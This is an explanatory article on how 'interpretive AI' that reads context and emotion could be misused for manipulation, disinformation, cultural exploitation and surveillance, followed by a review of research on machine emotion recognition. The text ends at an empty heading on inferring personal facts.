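# Misuse of interpretive AI: manipulation, disinformation, cultural exploitation and invasive monitoring

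## What interpretive AI is and how it could be misused

Interpretive AI is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that would treat context, ambiguity and cultural meaning as part of its task, and could present several valid readings of the same material. For example, a conventional program that transcribes medical consultations might tag a patient's remark as "negative". An interpretive one would explain what the remark means from that patient, in that conversation, and offer a second reading where the words allow one. The researchers who proposed such systems in 2025 also warned that people could misuse them for manipulation, disinformation, cultural exploitation and invasive monitoring.

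The proposal comes from *Doing AI Differently* (Hemment, Kommers and colleagues, 2025), a white paper with more than fifty authors. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, led the work with the University of Edinburgh and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, a public research funder, and published the paper on 31 July 2025. Drew Hemment, one of the two lead authors, explained the motive in a launch statement, Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Why cultural complexity need to be built into AI design*, saying that current systems "often fail when nuance and context matter most."

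Hemment and colleagues define interpretive AI as "systems designed to engage with ambiguity, context, and plurality as core capabilities". Plurality means that more than one interpretation can be valid. Interpretive AI is easy to confuse with interpretable AI, an older and separate field in which researchers try to make a model's internal workings visible so that people can see how it reached a decision. A model could be good at interpreting without being interpretable, or interpretable without being good at interpreting.

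### The qualitative turn

The proposal rests on a claim by Hemment and colleagues that AI has taken a "qualitative turn". For most of the field's history, they argue, AI systems mostly produced numbers or worked within narrow tasks, and mathematics was the natural tool for analysing them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from a vast body of human writing and produce new text. Their outputs have more in common with the documents that historians and literary scholars study than with equations.

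Engineers usually measure progress with benchmarks, standard sets of tasks with agreed answers. That works for arithmetic, but no answer key exists for a letter of condolence, and a model with excellent scores may still write one that offends the family. Hemment and colleagues conclude that developers need methods from the humanities while they design a system, not only afterwards when critics examine its output.

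The claim is hard to dispute as a description of what goes into these models and what comes out. It shows less about what happens in between, where the models still compute with numbers, and the white paper acknowledges that mathematical analysis remains important. The white paper also calls interpretive AI a high-risk line of research, because many elements of interpretation are hard to formalise, and accepts that some kinds of cultural meaning may need protection from computers altogether.

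### Situatedness, plurality and ambiguity

The white paper leaves "interpretation" rather loose. Many of the same researchers tightened it the following year, when Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Computational hermeneutics*, set out three features that any interpreter has to deal with. (Hermeneutics is the theory of interpretation, which began with the reading of scripture and classical texts.)

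Situatedness means that meaning arises only in a context. A reader who opens *Huckleberry Finn* today relates to the book differently from a nineteenth-century American reader, although the words are the same. Plurality means that communities can hold different readings without either being mistaken. For example, AI-generated pictures that one audience dismisses as "slop" may have real aesthetic value for another. Ambiguity means that readings conflict, and that settling the conflict can destroy something of value. Software that works out whether "light" refers to illumination or to weight usefully removes an ambiguity, but removing every ambiguity from a poem makes it worse.

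Kommers and colleagues argue that generative AI already "does" interpretation in this sense, and they base this on how language models work. A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers that encodes the contexts in which it tends to occur. A component called self-attention then adjusts each list according to the others in the passage. Scholars of hermeneutics have long described reading as a similar process, a circle in which a reader understands the part through the whole and revises their understanding of the whole through the part. The comparison is suggestive, but it is only an analogy. Kommers and colleagues say that the models do not interpret in the way people do. Their article is a perspective piece and reports no experiment on whether a model's readings match those of a skilled human.

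Other scholars object to saying that models interpret or understand. The first of eight claims in *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* (2025) is that "Models make words, but people make meaning". Razeghi (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, reserves understanding for humans, who live in a history and can answer for their conclusions. On this view, a model produces only "candidate readings", which become interpretations when a person takes them up.

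This dispute matters less to the study of misuse than one might expect, because a fraudster needs only text that fits a grieving person often enough, whether or not the machine that produces it understands grief. If anything, Razeghi's position simplifies the moral question, since it leaves people entirely responsible for a reading and for what someone does with it.

### Thick and thin description

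The programme takes its idea of a good interpretation from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz. A thin description records only the behaviour, or a number, while a thick description includes the context that gives the behaviour its meaning. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a raised thumb, which usually signals approval in Western countries but can be taken as contempt in parts of the Middle East and Africa. "He raised his thumb" is a thin description that is true in both places. A thick description would add who raised it, to whom, where, and what the people present took it to mean. A company that counted every raised thumb as approval would misclassify some insults.

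A description can be thicker or thinner by degrees, and the difference is not simply between words and numbers, since plenty of prose is thin and several measurements taken together can capture some context. Writing a thick description has always taken a trained person, so governments and companies that deal with millions of people have relied on thin measures such as gross domestic product, test scores and counts of clicks.

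Kommers and colleagues propose that language models could remove this bottleneck, and they sketch a procedure based on qualitative coding, a social science method. A researcher looking for signs of psychological distress in social media posts, for example, first writes a "code", a careful account of what to look for, such as the way people's punctuation changes when they are enraged. Assistants then read each post and score it from 0 (not present) to 3 (highly present). The method is slow because every new question needs an expert to write a new code. In the proposed version, a language model would write the code for the situation at hand and apply it, while professional human coders would judge a sample of the same posts as a check. Cultural meaning would then become "legible" to large institutions, meaning that their information systems could register and process it. Kommers and colleagues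 offer this as a position rather than a finished method, and concede that it could go wrong in many ways.

### Four dangers and four safeguards

Section 3.4 of *Doing AI Differently* lists nine barriers and risks in a table. Most concern the programme's own prospects, such as shrinking humanities departments, commercial pressure and technical difficulty. Under "Risk of misuse", the paper says in a single sentence that people could exploit sophisticated interpretive AI for "persuasive manipulation, sophisticated disinformation, cultural exploitation, or invasive monitoring".

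The table defines none of these terms, so each needs a working definition:

- Manipulation is influence that bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning. Philosophers disagree about where exactly it begins.
- Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads with intent to deceive.
- Cultural exploitation is profiting from a community's knowledge, symbols or style without its consent, or using them as a lever on its members.
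- Invasive monitoring is observing or inferring people's feelings, opinions or private meanings without a justification they could accept.

The next column lists four safeguards. An "ethics-by-design framework" would build ethical limits into a model as it is developed instead of adding them at the end. Under "adversarial testing protocols", testers would try to make a system cause harm in order to find its weaknesses, a practice known as red teaming. "Independent oversight mechanisms" would have systems scrutinized by people who answer to neither the developer nor the user. Separate detection technologies would identify misuse.

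Hemment and colleagues cite no study or case in support of the four dangers and do not estimate how likely any of them is. They do not say which safeguard addresses which danger, who would do the testing, or what powers an overseer would have. The row on harm to artists is more concrete, with calls for licensing, compensation and mandatory disclosure of artistic data. None of the programme's five workstreams focuses on misuse, although one long-term aim, evidence that AI can engage with cultures without undermining communities' self-determination, comes close to addressing exploitation. The lack of detail is perhaps to be expected in a white paper that seeks research funding, and it does not make the dangers less plausible, but the evidence for them has to come from elsewhere.

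Section 2.8 of the white paper, on unintended consequences, gives a little more detail. It also lists four concerns, two of which overlap with those in the table. One is sophisticated manipulation, where Hemment and colleagues expect culturally targeted persuasion in advertising, political messaging and the design of online platforms. The other is cultural appropriation at scale, in which systems trained on a culture exploit that knowledge without the community's consent. The remaining two are interpretive homogenisation, a narrowing of interpretation towards dominant narratives, and the displacement of people such as translators and artists. The section does not mention disinformation or monitoring.

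The remedies differ as well. Section 2.8 asks developers to design safeguards with the communities concerned, and to build in provenance tracking (a record of where material came from) and contestability (a way for people to challenge a reading). These measures would help most when a system's operator means well, because an operator who intends to deceive has good reason to leave them out. That is presumably why the table lists outside testing, oversight and detection instead.

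### Misuse and error

Misuse is the deliberate use of a system against the interests or rights of the people it affects. Homogenisation and displacement differ from misuse because both can happen without anyone wishing harm. Error is also different because it is an accidental failure, such as when a hospital's software misreads a patient's joke as a symptom. An insurer that secretly runs similar software over calls to find customers too anxious to contest a refusal is misusing it, even if the software works perfectly.

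Razeghi describes a kind of error particular to interpretation, which he calls "interpretive misplacement". A model produces a fluent reading of, say, a statute. The user treats it as the settled meaning, although the model has not declared which sources and values the reading rests on, has offered no defensible alternative, and has not shown which passages support it. Nobody in this story intends harm, and every sentence in the output may be plausible. The harm is that a court or school can no longer tell what it has committed itself to, or on what grounds. (Razeghi also notes that research on automation has its own use of the word "misuse", for people's over-reliance on a machine. In the terms used here that is error.)

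This distinction is easily confused with the one between systems that work and systems that don't. Kommers and colleagues raise two objections to their own proposal. The first is that it will fail because designers will apply one culture's standard where it doesn't belong, and the mistake will be harder to notice because the system is presented as respecting context. The second is that it will succeed and give bad actors, as well as good ones, a powerful tool. They give the example of a state that could police "thoughtcrime", as in George Orwell's *1984*, without large numbers of informants by running automated qualitative analysis on people's online data.

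The accuracy of an interpretive AI system does not determine whether it is being misused. A government that scores its citizens' posts for disloyalty is misusing the system either way, because accurate scores expose dissidents and inaccurate ones lead the police to investigate people who were joking. Evidence that a system reads people poorly therefore does not show that it is safe.

### Purpose-built systems and general chatbots

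Systems built from the start to interpret, in the white paper's sense, are still research projects. UKRI, the UK's national research funding body, offers up to five grants to teams from the UK, Canada and the United States through *Artificial intelligence humanities sandpits*, a call for proposals that follows from the white paper. Projects had to start by 1 October 2026 and may run for 18 months, and the expected results include working prototypes and new benchmarks. Applicants had to explain how they would minimise "research misuse or accidental harm" as part of an answer on ethics of at most 500 words.

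General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini can do a good deal of interpretive work on request, although nobody designed them around plurality or ambiguity. Kommers and colleagues point out that developers built the underlying models to produce almost any kind of cultural material in almost any context. For example, research that Kommers and colleagues review found that language models can use context to tell the coded sense from the innocent one in a "dog whistle", a phrase that sounds harmless to a general audience but carries a second, often offensive meaning for a chosen one. Razeghi adds that users can ask a model to answer from a given perspective, set out rival interpretations side by side, or work from supplied documents, all with present-day prompts and software.

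The main things the general systems lack are the restraints that the white paper hopes to build in, such as provenance tracking and ways to contest a reading. These systems are already widely used, and Razeghi finds people treating their outputs as reasons in courts, classrooms and policy work. Hemment and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding interpretive AI might not remove the dangers they list. A propagandist or an intrusive employer does not need to wait for the grant-funded prototypes, and most of the available evidence on misuse concerns chatbots and commercial emotion-reading software, which are not called interpretive AI.

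## The argument that better interpretation makes misuse worse

*Doing AI Differently* warns that AI systems that become better at inferring nuance, context and cultural meaning "may enable more sophisticated manipulation". Behind that sentence stands an argument with four premises:

1. AI can now interpret what people mean and feel, cheaply and in large numbers.
2. Whoever can interpret people can influence or control them better.
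3. Some who hold this ability will want to use it against those people.
4. Existing safeguards will not stop them.

If all four are true, misuse will grow as the ability to interpret grows.

The argument concludes that misuse gets worse as interpretation improves, so premise 2 has to mean that each improvement brings some extra influence. If a generic message moves a grieving person as much as a carefully tailored one, better interpretation doesn't make a manipulator more powerful. Making messages easier to produce is a separate way to increase harm. A fraudster who used to write to ten bereaved people a day and can now write to ten thousand will do more harm even if the letters are no more perceptive.

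Influence also differs from control. An advertiser has to change what a person believes or does, but police who find disloyal remarks in someone's messages can simply arrest her. Evidence that AI is bad at persuasion would therefore not refute the part of premise 2 about control.

Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, defend the part about influence by arguing that the model that best predicts a person's beliefs is also the one best placed to change them. This doesn't necessarily follow, since a meteorologist can predict rain without being able to stop it. To change a belief, a persuader has to know what would move the person, which is different from knowing what she thinks now. They are more convincing when they point to a historical pattern that supports premise 3. When people have learned to measure something, from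 chemical compounds to markets, someone has then used the knowledge for control.

### Legibility

*Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James C. Scott, describes how governments tried to make societies "legible" long before computers existed. They recorded and rearranged people, land and goods so that an official from elsewhere could identify, count and tax them. Permanent surnames, standard weights and land registers all served this purpose.

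Scott gives an example in his 2010 Cato Unbound essay, *The Trouble with the View from Above*. People in Durham, Connecticut, call the road to the next town the Guilford Road, while people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Each name is useful to residents because it shows where the road goes. But several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road, so an ambulance dispatcher would have to ask which one the caller meant. The state calls the road Route 77, which has no local meaning but identifies exactly one road.

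Scott writes in the book that "legibility is a condition of manipulation." This is a weaker claim than premise 2, though it sounds similar. He uses "manipulation" to mean any large intervention in society, including vaccination and literacy campaigns. He is also saying that a state needs legibility before it can intervene, which doesn't imply that a state with more legibility will intervene more.

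Scott thinks legibility serves both welfare and tyranny. On his account, the worst disasters of state planning, such as the collectivisation of Soviet farms, needed four things together: a legible society, an ideology with too much faith in scientific planning, an authoritarian state willing to use force, and a civil society too weak to resist. These resemble the four premises, since both lists include ability, motive and a lack of restraint. However, Scott mostly wants to explain why well-intended schemes failed, and he blames planners for ignoring local knowledge. Premise 3, by contrast, is about people who act against those they interpret, and their schemes may work.

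Kommers and colleagues, in *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, extend the idea of legibility from numbers to meaning. A music streaming company can record which artists a listener plays most, but not whether she likes a song for its beat or its lyrics, or how it affects her. A language model that read what listeners wrote about their music could recover some of this context.

That would repair the fault Scott complains of but also remove a protection. Outsiders have usually needed a local guide to make sense of an illegible community. Scott mentions the film *Witness*, in which a detective can't use the telephone directory to find an Amish boy because the Amish have no telephones, and many of them share a surname. He makes no progress until the boy's mother helps him. A guide can refuse or mislead, and so can a whole population. When Florence tried in 1427 to record its inhabitants' names and wealth,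 the census failed largely because Tuscans stalled. A language model that has learned a community's jokes and slang from its public writing could do some of the guide's work without giving the community a chance to refuse.

Opacity can also protect abusers. The economist Brad DeLong replied to Scott in Cato Unbound's *Perhaps Sometimes* (2010) with the case of Flavius Apion, a late Roman landlord whose hired men beat tenants who displeased him. DeLong argued that a state cannot protect people it cannot see. But the case also complicates his argument, because Apion headed the emperor's bureaucracy and would have received any better records of the countryside.

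### Harm through failure and harm through success

Kommers and colleagues raise two objections to their own proposal, that it could fail to capture meaning and that it could succeed and help a state police thought. Their precedent for failure is social media. After critics urged platforms to support meaningful contact between people, at least one large company said it had changed its recommendation algorithm to do so. Observers disagreed about whether the change worked or merely replaced one superficial metric with another.

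The two objections are compatible, because a single system can harm some people by misreading them and others by reading them correctly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government screens the messages of a million people, of whom 1,000 are dissidents. Its system recognises 90% of the dissidents and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, so the police receive the names of 900 dissidents and 49,950 other people. If engineers improve the system until it recognises 99% of the dissidents and wrongly flags only 0.5% of everyone else, the number of mistaken names falls to 4,995, but 90 more dissidents are exposed.

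The two harms call for different policies. Accuracy standards, tests in each culture where an institution uses the system, and a right to contest a reading all reduce harm through failure. But accuracy standards would help the government in this example find the last hundred dissidents. Harm through success calls for rules about who may interpret whom, with what data and for what ends, including outright bans. Those rules would not help a patient whose symptoms are misread by a system the hospital is allowed to use.

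### How reading people changes them

Kommers and colleagues also consider two theorists who doubt that anyone can make a culture legible without changing it. Donna Haraway argues that all knowledge is partial and depends on the knower's place in history and society. On her view, designers who treat a system's readings as neutral impose their own perspective on everyone else. Karen Barad argues that making something legible transforms it. A company that measures preferences, for example, also creates the categories in which its users can express them. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026) makes a similar point about language models, whose statistical patterns reflect whichever languages and cultures dominate the training data.

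Scott's essay describes how France, from the 1790s until 1917, taxed houses by their doors and windows, which an assessor could count from outside. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible, and according to Scott the damage to their health lasted more than a century.

This complicates the argument about misuse. Workers who know that their employer interprets their messages may start to write blander ones. The employer's readings then become less accurate, which counts against premise 1. But the employer has also changed how its staff talk to each other, which is a kind of control. Jacob Levy (2010) points out in *Letters Department* that Scott's planners reshaped society to make it easier to know, and often learned much of what they needed.

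Guilbeault and colleagues expect AI to make cultures harder to forecast even as it measures them more precisely, because people use the same models to describe a culture and to build agents that act on it. In their example, a pollster finds a new cluster of opinion among voters. Campaigns then write messages for those voters, the messages change what the voters think, and the pollster's findings go out of date. If this is right, those who interpret people may gain influence over them without much control over its effects.

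### The political objection

The remaining objection is that the problem is political rather than technical. Even if a system could represent meaning well, powerful institutions might not use it for anyone's benefit. Kommers and colleagues concede that these institutions "probably wouldn't", but reply that political solutions first need technology to support them.

Some solutions to misuse require interpretive technology. A regulator who suspected a company of exploiting grief in ten million personalised messages could not read them all, and would need software that recognises grief and pressure. A public service that wants to respond to what people write in their own words may need similar software. Other solutions do not require this technology. A legislature could already forbid employers to analyse private messages, and a union could bargain for the same rule.

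The reply also leaves out timing. Institutions that already have power can use the technology as soon as it exists, while laws and oversight bodies take years to establish. Guilbeault and colleagues note that the most advanced models require capital, computing power and data that a few corporations and states hold. These corporations and states therefore have the power to steer a culture, and they benefit from doing so.

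A better defence for Kommers and colleagues would be that the technology will arrive whether or not they help to build it. Guilbeault and colleagues offer some support for this from recent history. Within about a year of the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, Google had used it to build a model for analysing text and OpenAI one for generating text. Google had reasons not to build the second kind, but OpenAI built it anyway. If restraint by one group achieves so little, however, the political work cannot wait for the technology to mature. *Doing AI Differently*, which shares several authors with *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, grants that "no technical solution alone" can resolve the difficulties.

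### One widow and five readers

An invented case shows how much depends on who does the interpreting. A woman's husband dies after they move abroad together. She writes to her sister that she has cooked for two again. She asks a chatbot what it costs to send a body home for burial, and tells a colleague, "Perhaps it is time I went home." A keyword search would find little here. An interpretive system could infer that she is grieving, short of money and torn between two countries. It could also flag her last remark as ambiguous, since she may mean returning to her country of birth, finishing her shift or, at worst, dying.

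A support service that reads the messages with her permission can reach her early, in her own language and with some knowledge of her mourning customs. It also has the most use for knowing that her remark is ambiguous, because a counsellor who knows it has three possible meanings will ask her which one she meant.

An advertiser learns when to reach her and where she is vulnerable. Stuff's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you* (2026) describes how language models can mine people's past chatbot conversations about relationships, health and money to aim messages at their weaknesses. An airline that offers her a cheap ticket may be helping her, but a lender that offers an expensive loan on the evening she asks about burial costs is probably exploiting her. The company behind the chatbot can also affect how much she reveals through the role it gives the system. Kommers and colleagues observe in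 *Computational hermeneutics* that people make different assumptions about a system that acts as a therapist and one that acts as an assistant.

A propagandist can take from the interpretation both a grievance and the language to express it. He might tell her that her new country never wanted her husband, in phrases she associates with people she trusts. RUSI's *It's the Algorithm, Stupid*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, warns that hostile actors could extract insights about whole populations from what people reveal to AI systems, if companies store the data abroad. With such insights, he could write for recently bereaved migrants as a group.

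A seller of cultural data gains a product without trying to change her mind. The product might be a collection of her community's laments and proverbs, with notes on what they mean and when people use them. The seller can offer it to companies that want to sound familiar to that community. Her employer gains a forecast of what she will do. If the system predicts that she will leave, her manager can decline to renew her contract without ever mentioning the reason.

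All five start from the same interpretation, so a developer who made the system less perceptive to hinder the lender would also make it less useful to the counsellor. They differ in how much error they can tolerate. The support service has to be right about this woman, while the advertiser and the propagandist can be wrong about most people and still benefit from the rest. If the employer wrongly predicts that she will leave and she loses her job as a result, it may never discover the mistake, because she can no longer show that she meant to stay.

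Premise 2 does not cover the seller of cultural data, because the seller neither influences nor controls the woman. To cover cultural exploitation, the premise must include the claim that whoever can interpret people can also profit from what they mean.

### Evidence for each premise

Premise 1 can be tested against measurements of how accurately machines read emotion and meaning. For premise 2, the main test of influence is whether messages tailored to a person persuade them more than generic ones. The philosophical debate over manipulation is relevant to which kinds of influence count as misuse. Documented cases of disinformation, cultural exploitation and invasive monitoring show whether people act as premise 3 predicts. The monitoring cases also test whether interpretation lets institutions control people without persuading them, and the cultural cases test whether it lets outsiders profit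 from a community's meanings. Premise 4 depends on how reliably adversarial testing finds manipulative behaviour, and on whether design limits, misuse detection and independent oversight can restrain people who want to avoid them.

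## How well machines read emotion and meaning

The argument about misuse starts from the claim that AI can interpret what people mean and feel. This involves at least four tasks, and a system can succeed at one while failing at another. In the widow's case, a camera could classify her expression at work as a smile, but inferring how she feels behind the smile is a separate task. A third task is inferring facts about her. For example, a model could infer from her question about sending a body home for burial that her family comes from abroad. A fourth is understanding why she told her sister that she had cooked for two again, which requires knowing what those words mean to the two of them.

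| Task | Input | Output | Standard for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying an expression | A face, a voice or a video clip | A label such as "happy" or "hesitant" | Labels from people who watched or listened |
| Inferring a feeling | The same signals, or text | An emotion, or a rating of its pleasantness and intensity | The person's own report |
| Inferring personal facts | Posts and messages | Age, home town, income, personality | Known facts, questionnaires or investigators' findings |
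| Interpreting shared meaning | Words or symbols with their context | An account of what they mean to a group | The judgement of the group's members |

### Classifying expressions

Older systems used a neural network to extract visual features from a photograph and a classifier to turn those features into one of a few emotion labels. Researchers now also ask multimodal models, which accept pictures, sound or video as well as text, to name the emotion directly. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of these models on 11,072 photographs from four public collections. Each model received a photograph, an instruction to act as an expert on facial expressions, and a list of possible emotions. Its answer counted as correct if it matched the photograph's existing label in the collection.

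Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised emotions most accurately, with 61.55% correct, compared with about 13% for guessing. Accuracy varied widely between emotions. More than half of the models recognised happiness over 80% of the time, but the best score for contempt was 20.49%, and several models never recognised it. GPT-5 scored 23% overall, largely because it answered "neutral" when a picture was blurry.

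A company could exceed these scores with a purpose-built system. Zhang and colleagues trained a much smaller model specifically on faces, and it outperformed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A survey, *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning* (2025), also found that general models performed worse than specialised ones on video.

The task remains hard for models even with the extra information that video and sound provide. *E³mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the emotions that people express in videos and the emotions that videos evoke in viewers. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 67% of questions about evoked emotion in a single video, but its score fell to 49% when it had to compare two videos. Guessing would score 40% in both cases. These results may overstate GPT-5.4's ability, because it helped draft labels for the benchmark, which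 people then checked.

*Face Is Not All You Need* (2026) describes a test of seven models with degraded or missing signals, which are common in ordinary recordings. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, had an F1 score of 46.61 out of 100. F1 combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its answers that are right. When the face was unclear, removing the sound cut Gemini's score from 49.8 to 37.3.

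Commercial interest has moved from basic emotions to states that matter in conversation. *Social Signal Bench* (Ravi, Bargum and colleagues, 2026) tests ten "social signals", including hesitation, interest and scepticism. Most of the researchers work for the company Interhuman AI, and they first chose the signals with sales training in mind. At least three trained raters marked each clip in the expert-labelled part of the data. Their agreement was low for several signals, at 0.33 for uncertainty, 0.25 for stress, 0.23 for scepticism and 0.19 for interest, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

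Ravi and colleagues responded by changing the scoring to give partial credit for near misses, such as "hesitation" for "uncertainty", and more weight to labels that several raters were confident about. On this measure, the specialised models they used to label further data scored 54.8 out of 100 on video and 65.4 on sound, although the high share of "confidence" labels distorts the sound score.

That is a sensible way to treat ambiguous material, but it can't produce an agreed answer when people disagree. If three trained raters often disagree about whether a customer is interested, no model can match all of them. Zhang and colleagues tested models from 2025, and several of those in *Face Is Not All You Need* were small, cheap versions, so the strongest current models may well score higher, though they would still be scored against the same labels.

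### The dispute over facial expressions

If each emotion had its own expression, a machine could detect a feeling by classifying the expression. The psychologist Paul Ekman developed basic-emotion theory, which is close to this idea. According to the theory, a few emotions, such as anger and fear, each produce a characteristic expression across cultures, though social norms lead people to hide or exaggerate it.

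*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), the best-known challenge to reading emotion from faces, reviewed the evidence for six emotions. A summary of the same title by the journal's publisher, the Association for Psychological Science, sets out the review's four criteria. A scowl is reliable evidence of anger if angry people usually scowl, and specific evidence if other people rarely do. Both patterns must generalise across studies and populations. The evidence must also be valid, so researchers have to establish that the people who scowled really were angry.

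Barrett and colleagues found that people make the expected faces more often than chance, but not often enough to diagnose an emotion. They cite one analysis that pooled 47 studies and found the predicted expression in an average of 19% of emotional episodes. Most studies did not report how often the expression appeared without the emotion, so nobody could tell how specific it was to the emotion. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*, Barrett says that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry and also scowl when they are concentrating.

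A camera can detect scowls perfectly and still misjudge anger, as an example with partly invented numbers shows. Suppose that call-centre workers are angry for 50 of every 1,000 minutes and scowl for a quarter of that time. Suppose they also scowl for 10% of the remaining 950 minutes. They would then scowl for 12.5 minutes while angry and 95 minutes while not angry. A camera that detected every scowl and labelled it as anger would be right only about 12% of the time.

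Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, pooled the studies again. The full predicted expression accompanied the emotion at an average rate of .13, which rose to .23 when they included partial expressions. The intensity of the expression correlated with the intensity of the reported emotion at .30. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions. Defenders of the theory read the same evidence differently. A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), argues that the association is up to one and a half times the size of an average effect in social psychology.

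Both sides can be right. A correlation of .30 is respectable evidence that faces and feelings are connected, which is enough to support the theory. But at that level, variation in one accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the other, which is too little to judge a particular person's mood from their face.

The theory has also changed since Ekman's early work. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro explain that its supporters now study gaze, voice, touch and movements of the head and body as well as the face. In an article that accompanied the 2019 review, Keltner and other colleagues argue that people express more than 20 emotions through combinations of these signals, and that expression varies with culture and situation. On this account, a system that looks only at faces fails because it uses too little evidence, and one that used more might do much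 better.

*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* examined how people in North America, Europe and Japan reacted to 2,185 emotive videos. The average expression of a video's viewers predicted their average feeling "with remarkable accuracy", but individual viewers varied a great deal. The average is enough for a studio that wants to know whether audiences find a film frightening, but a manager who wants to know whether one employee is frightened needs an individual reading, which is much less dependable.

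*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* describes an analysis of photographs in which actors responded to detailed scenarios. Of 13 categories of emotion, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity. People also rated the photographs differently when they knew the scenario.

### Observers' labels and felt emotion

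The labels in the benchmarks usually record what observers thought they saw, rather than what people felt. If they recorded what people felt, a model could learn whatever connection exists, and the problems above would not be serious.

Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, separate three questions that researchers have often run together: how people's faces move when they feel something, how accurately observers infer the feeling, and how observers respond to the look of a face, whatever the person feels. Two-thirds of the face-perception studies published between 2000 and 2020 used pictures from just four sources, mostly of people posing. An actor told to wrinkle his nose may not feel disgusted, so an observer who chooses "disgust" has matched the instruction, but there is no known feeling to compare the answer with.

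Research on trustworthiness shows that judgments can agree without being accurate. Dawel and colleagues note that people are poor at judging from a face who will behave in a trustworthy way, yet these impressions affect how people vote and how courts sentence offenders. A model that learned to predict such impressions would match human labels well but would be no use for judging anyone's honesty. It could also reproduce the prejudice in those impressions more consistently than a human judge.

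In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on podcast recordings that outside listeners had rated for arousal (how calm or excited the speaker sounded) and pleasantness (how negative or positive). To compare this with what speakers say they feel, they then tested the models on monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings immediately afterwards. Their measure of agreement is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for none.

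The models had learned to predict outside observers' ratings of the monologues, including the observers' mistakes. The model that worked from sound scored 0.48 for arousal against the observers' ratings, but only 0.03 against the speakers' own. The observers' arousal ratings also showed no agreement with the speakers'. For pleasantness, most models scored between 0.26 and 0.34 against the speakers' ratings, and the observers scored between 0.30 and 0.35.

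Results were better when actors rated their feelings after watching recordings of themselves. El-Tawil and colleagues think the delay is the likely reason, which is plausible because actors watching a recording see much of what an outside observer sees.

The researchers also found an exception that matters for misuse. A language model rated each passage's personal significance to the speaker from 1 to 5. In the monologues, agreement between the same model's estimates of pleasantness and the speakers' own ratings reached 0.8 for the most significant passages but was close to zero for the least significant. Because one model supplied both the estimates and the significance ratings, and the researchers checked only a tenth of the latter by hand, the exact figure needs confirmation. If the pattern holds, people are easiest to read when they talk about what matters most to them, such as a bereavement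 or a debt.

People also struggle to identify others' emotions from written text, but language models did better than human annotators in one study. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 American social media users to submit 729 of their own posts and mark which of 27 emotions each expressed, or "neutral". Human annotators and five language models then labelled the same posts. The models' combined answers scored an F1 of 0.40 (on a scale from 0 to 1). Annotators who shared the writer's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and those who differed on at least two of these scored 0.28.

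The models identified the emotions of a post's writer better than human strangers did, although neither did well. The models succeeded when a post contained an explicit cue, such as "thank you" for gratitude. One writer introduced a pet with "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove" and marked the post as expressing love, excitement and optimism, which few outsiders could have worked out from the words. The writers' own labels also have limits. Li and colleagues asked which emotions the post expressed, and some writers marked "neutral" on posts full of emotional language.

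Dawel and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports can be biased or lack insight, so part of the mismatch may come from people who misjudge their own feelings. Physical measurements don't show whether they do because, according to Barrett and colleagues, changes in the autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as heart rate, do not reliably distinguish one emotion from another.

### Emotional-intelligence tests

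Language models look far more capable when they reason about feelings described in a text. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five tests that psychologists had designed for people. In a typical question, an unpleasant supervisor has left Alfonso's workplace, and the model must choose whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Other questions are about how to calm oneself or help a colleague who has started to cry.

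Each model took every test ten times, and the average score was 81%, against 56% for the people on whom psychologists had originally validated the tests. The models led on all five, as the scores reported by Schlegel and colleagues show:

| Test | Six models | Human sample |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding emotions (short scenarios) | 78% | 60% |
| Understanding blended emotions | 85% | 67% |
| Managing emotions (short scenarios) | 78% | 52% |
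| Regulating one's own emotions at work | 86% | 56% |
| Managing other people's emotions at work | 75% | 45% |

The comparison somewhat overstates the models' advantage. The human samples were mainly students and paid online workers, and none was large. When Schlegel and colleagues later gave the tests, two of them in shortened form, to 467 British and American adults, the average was 62%, still well below the models' scores. The questions for some of the tests are also available online and may have been in the models' training data, although the models scored just as well on a workplace test whose questions are under copyright.

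The second half of the study makes it less likely that simple memorisation fully explains the results. ChatGPT-4 wrote new versions of all five tests, which people found about as difficult overall as the originals. Raters judged that 88% of the new scenarios did not closely resemble any of the old ones.

The tests measure knowledge about emotions. Alfonso is fictional, so he has no real feelings against which to check the answer key, which comes from experts or psychological theory. The scenario also states the relevant facts, whereas a real person might have reasons to miss an unpleasant supervisor that no text mentions. A high score therefore means that a model can identify what people usually feel in a given situation and which responses usually help. Counsellors rely heavily on this ability, and con artists could use it too.

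### Personal facts from ordinary writing

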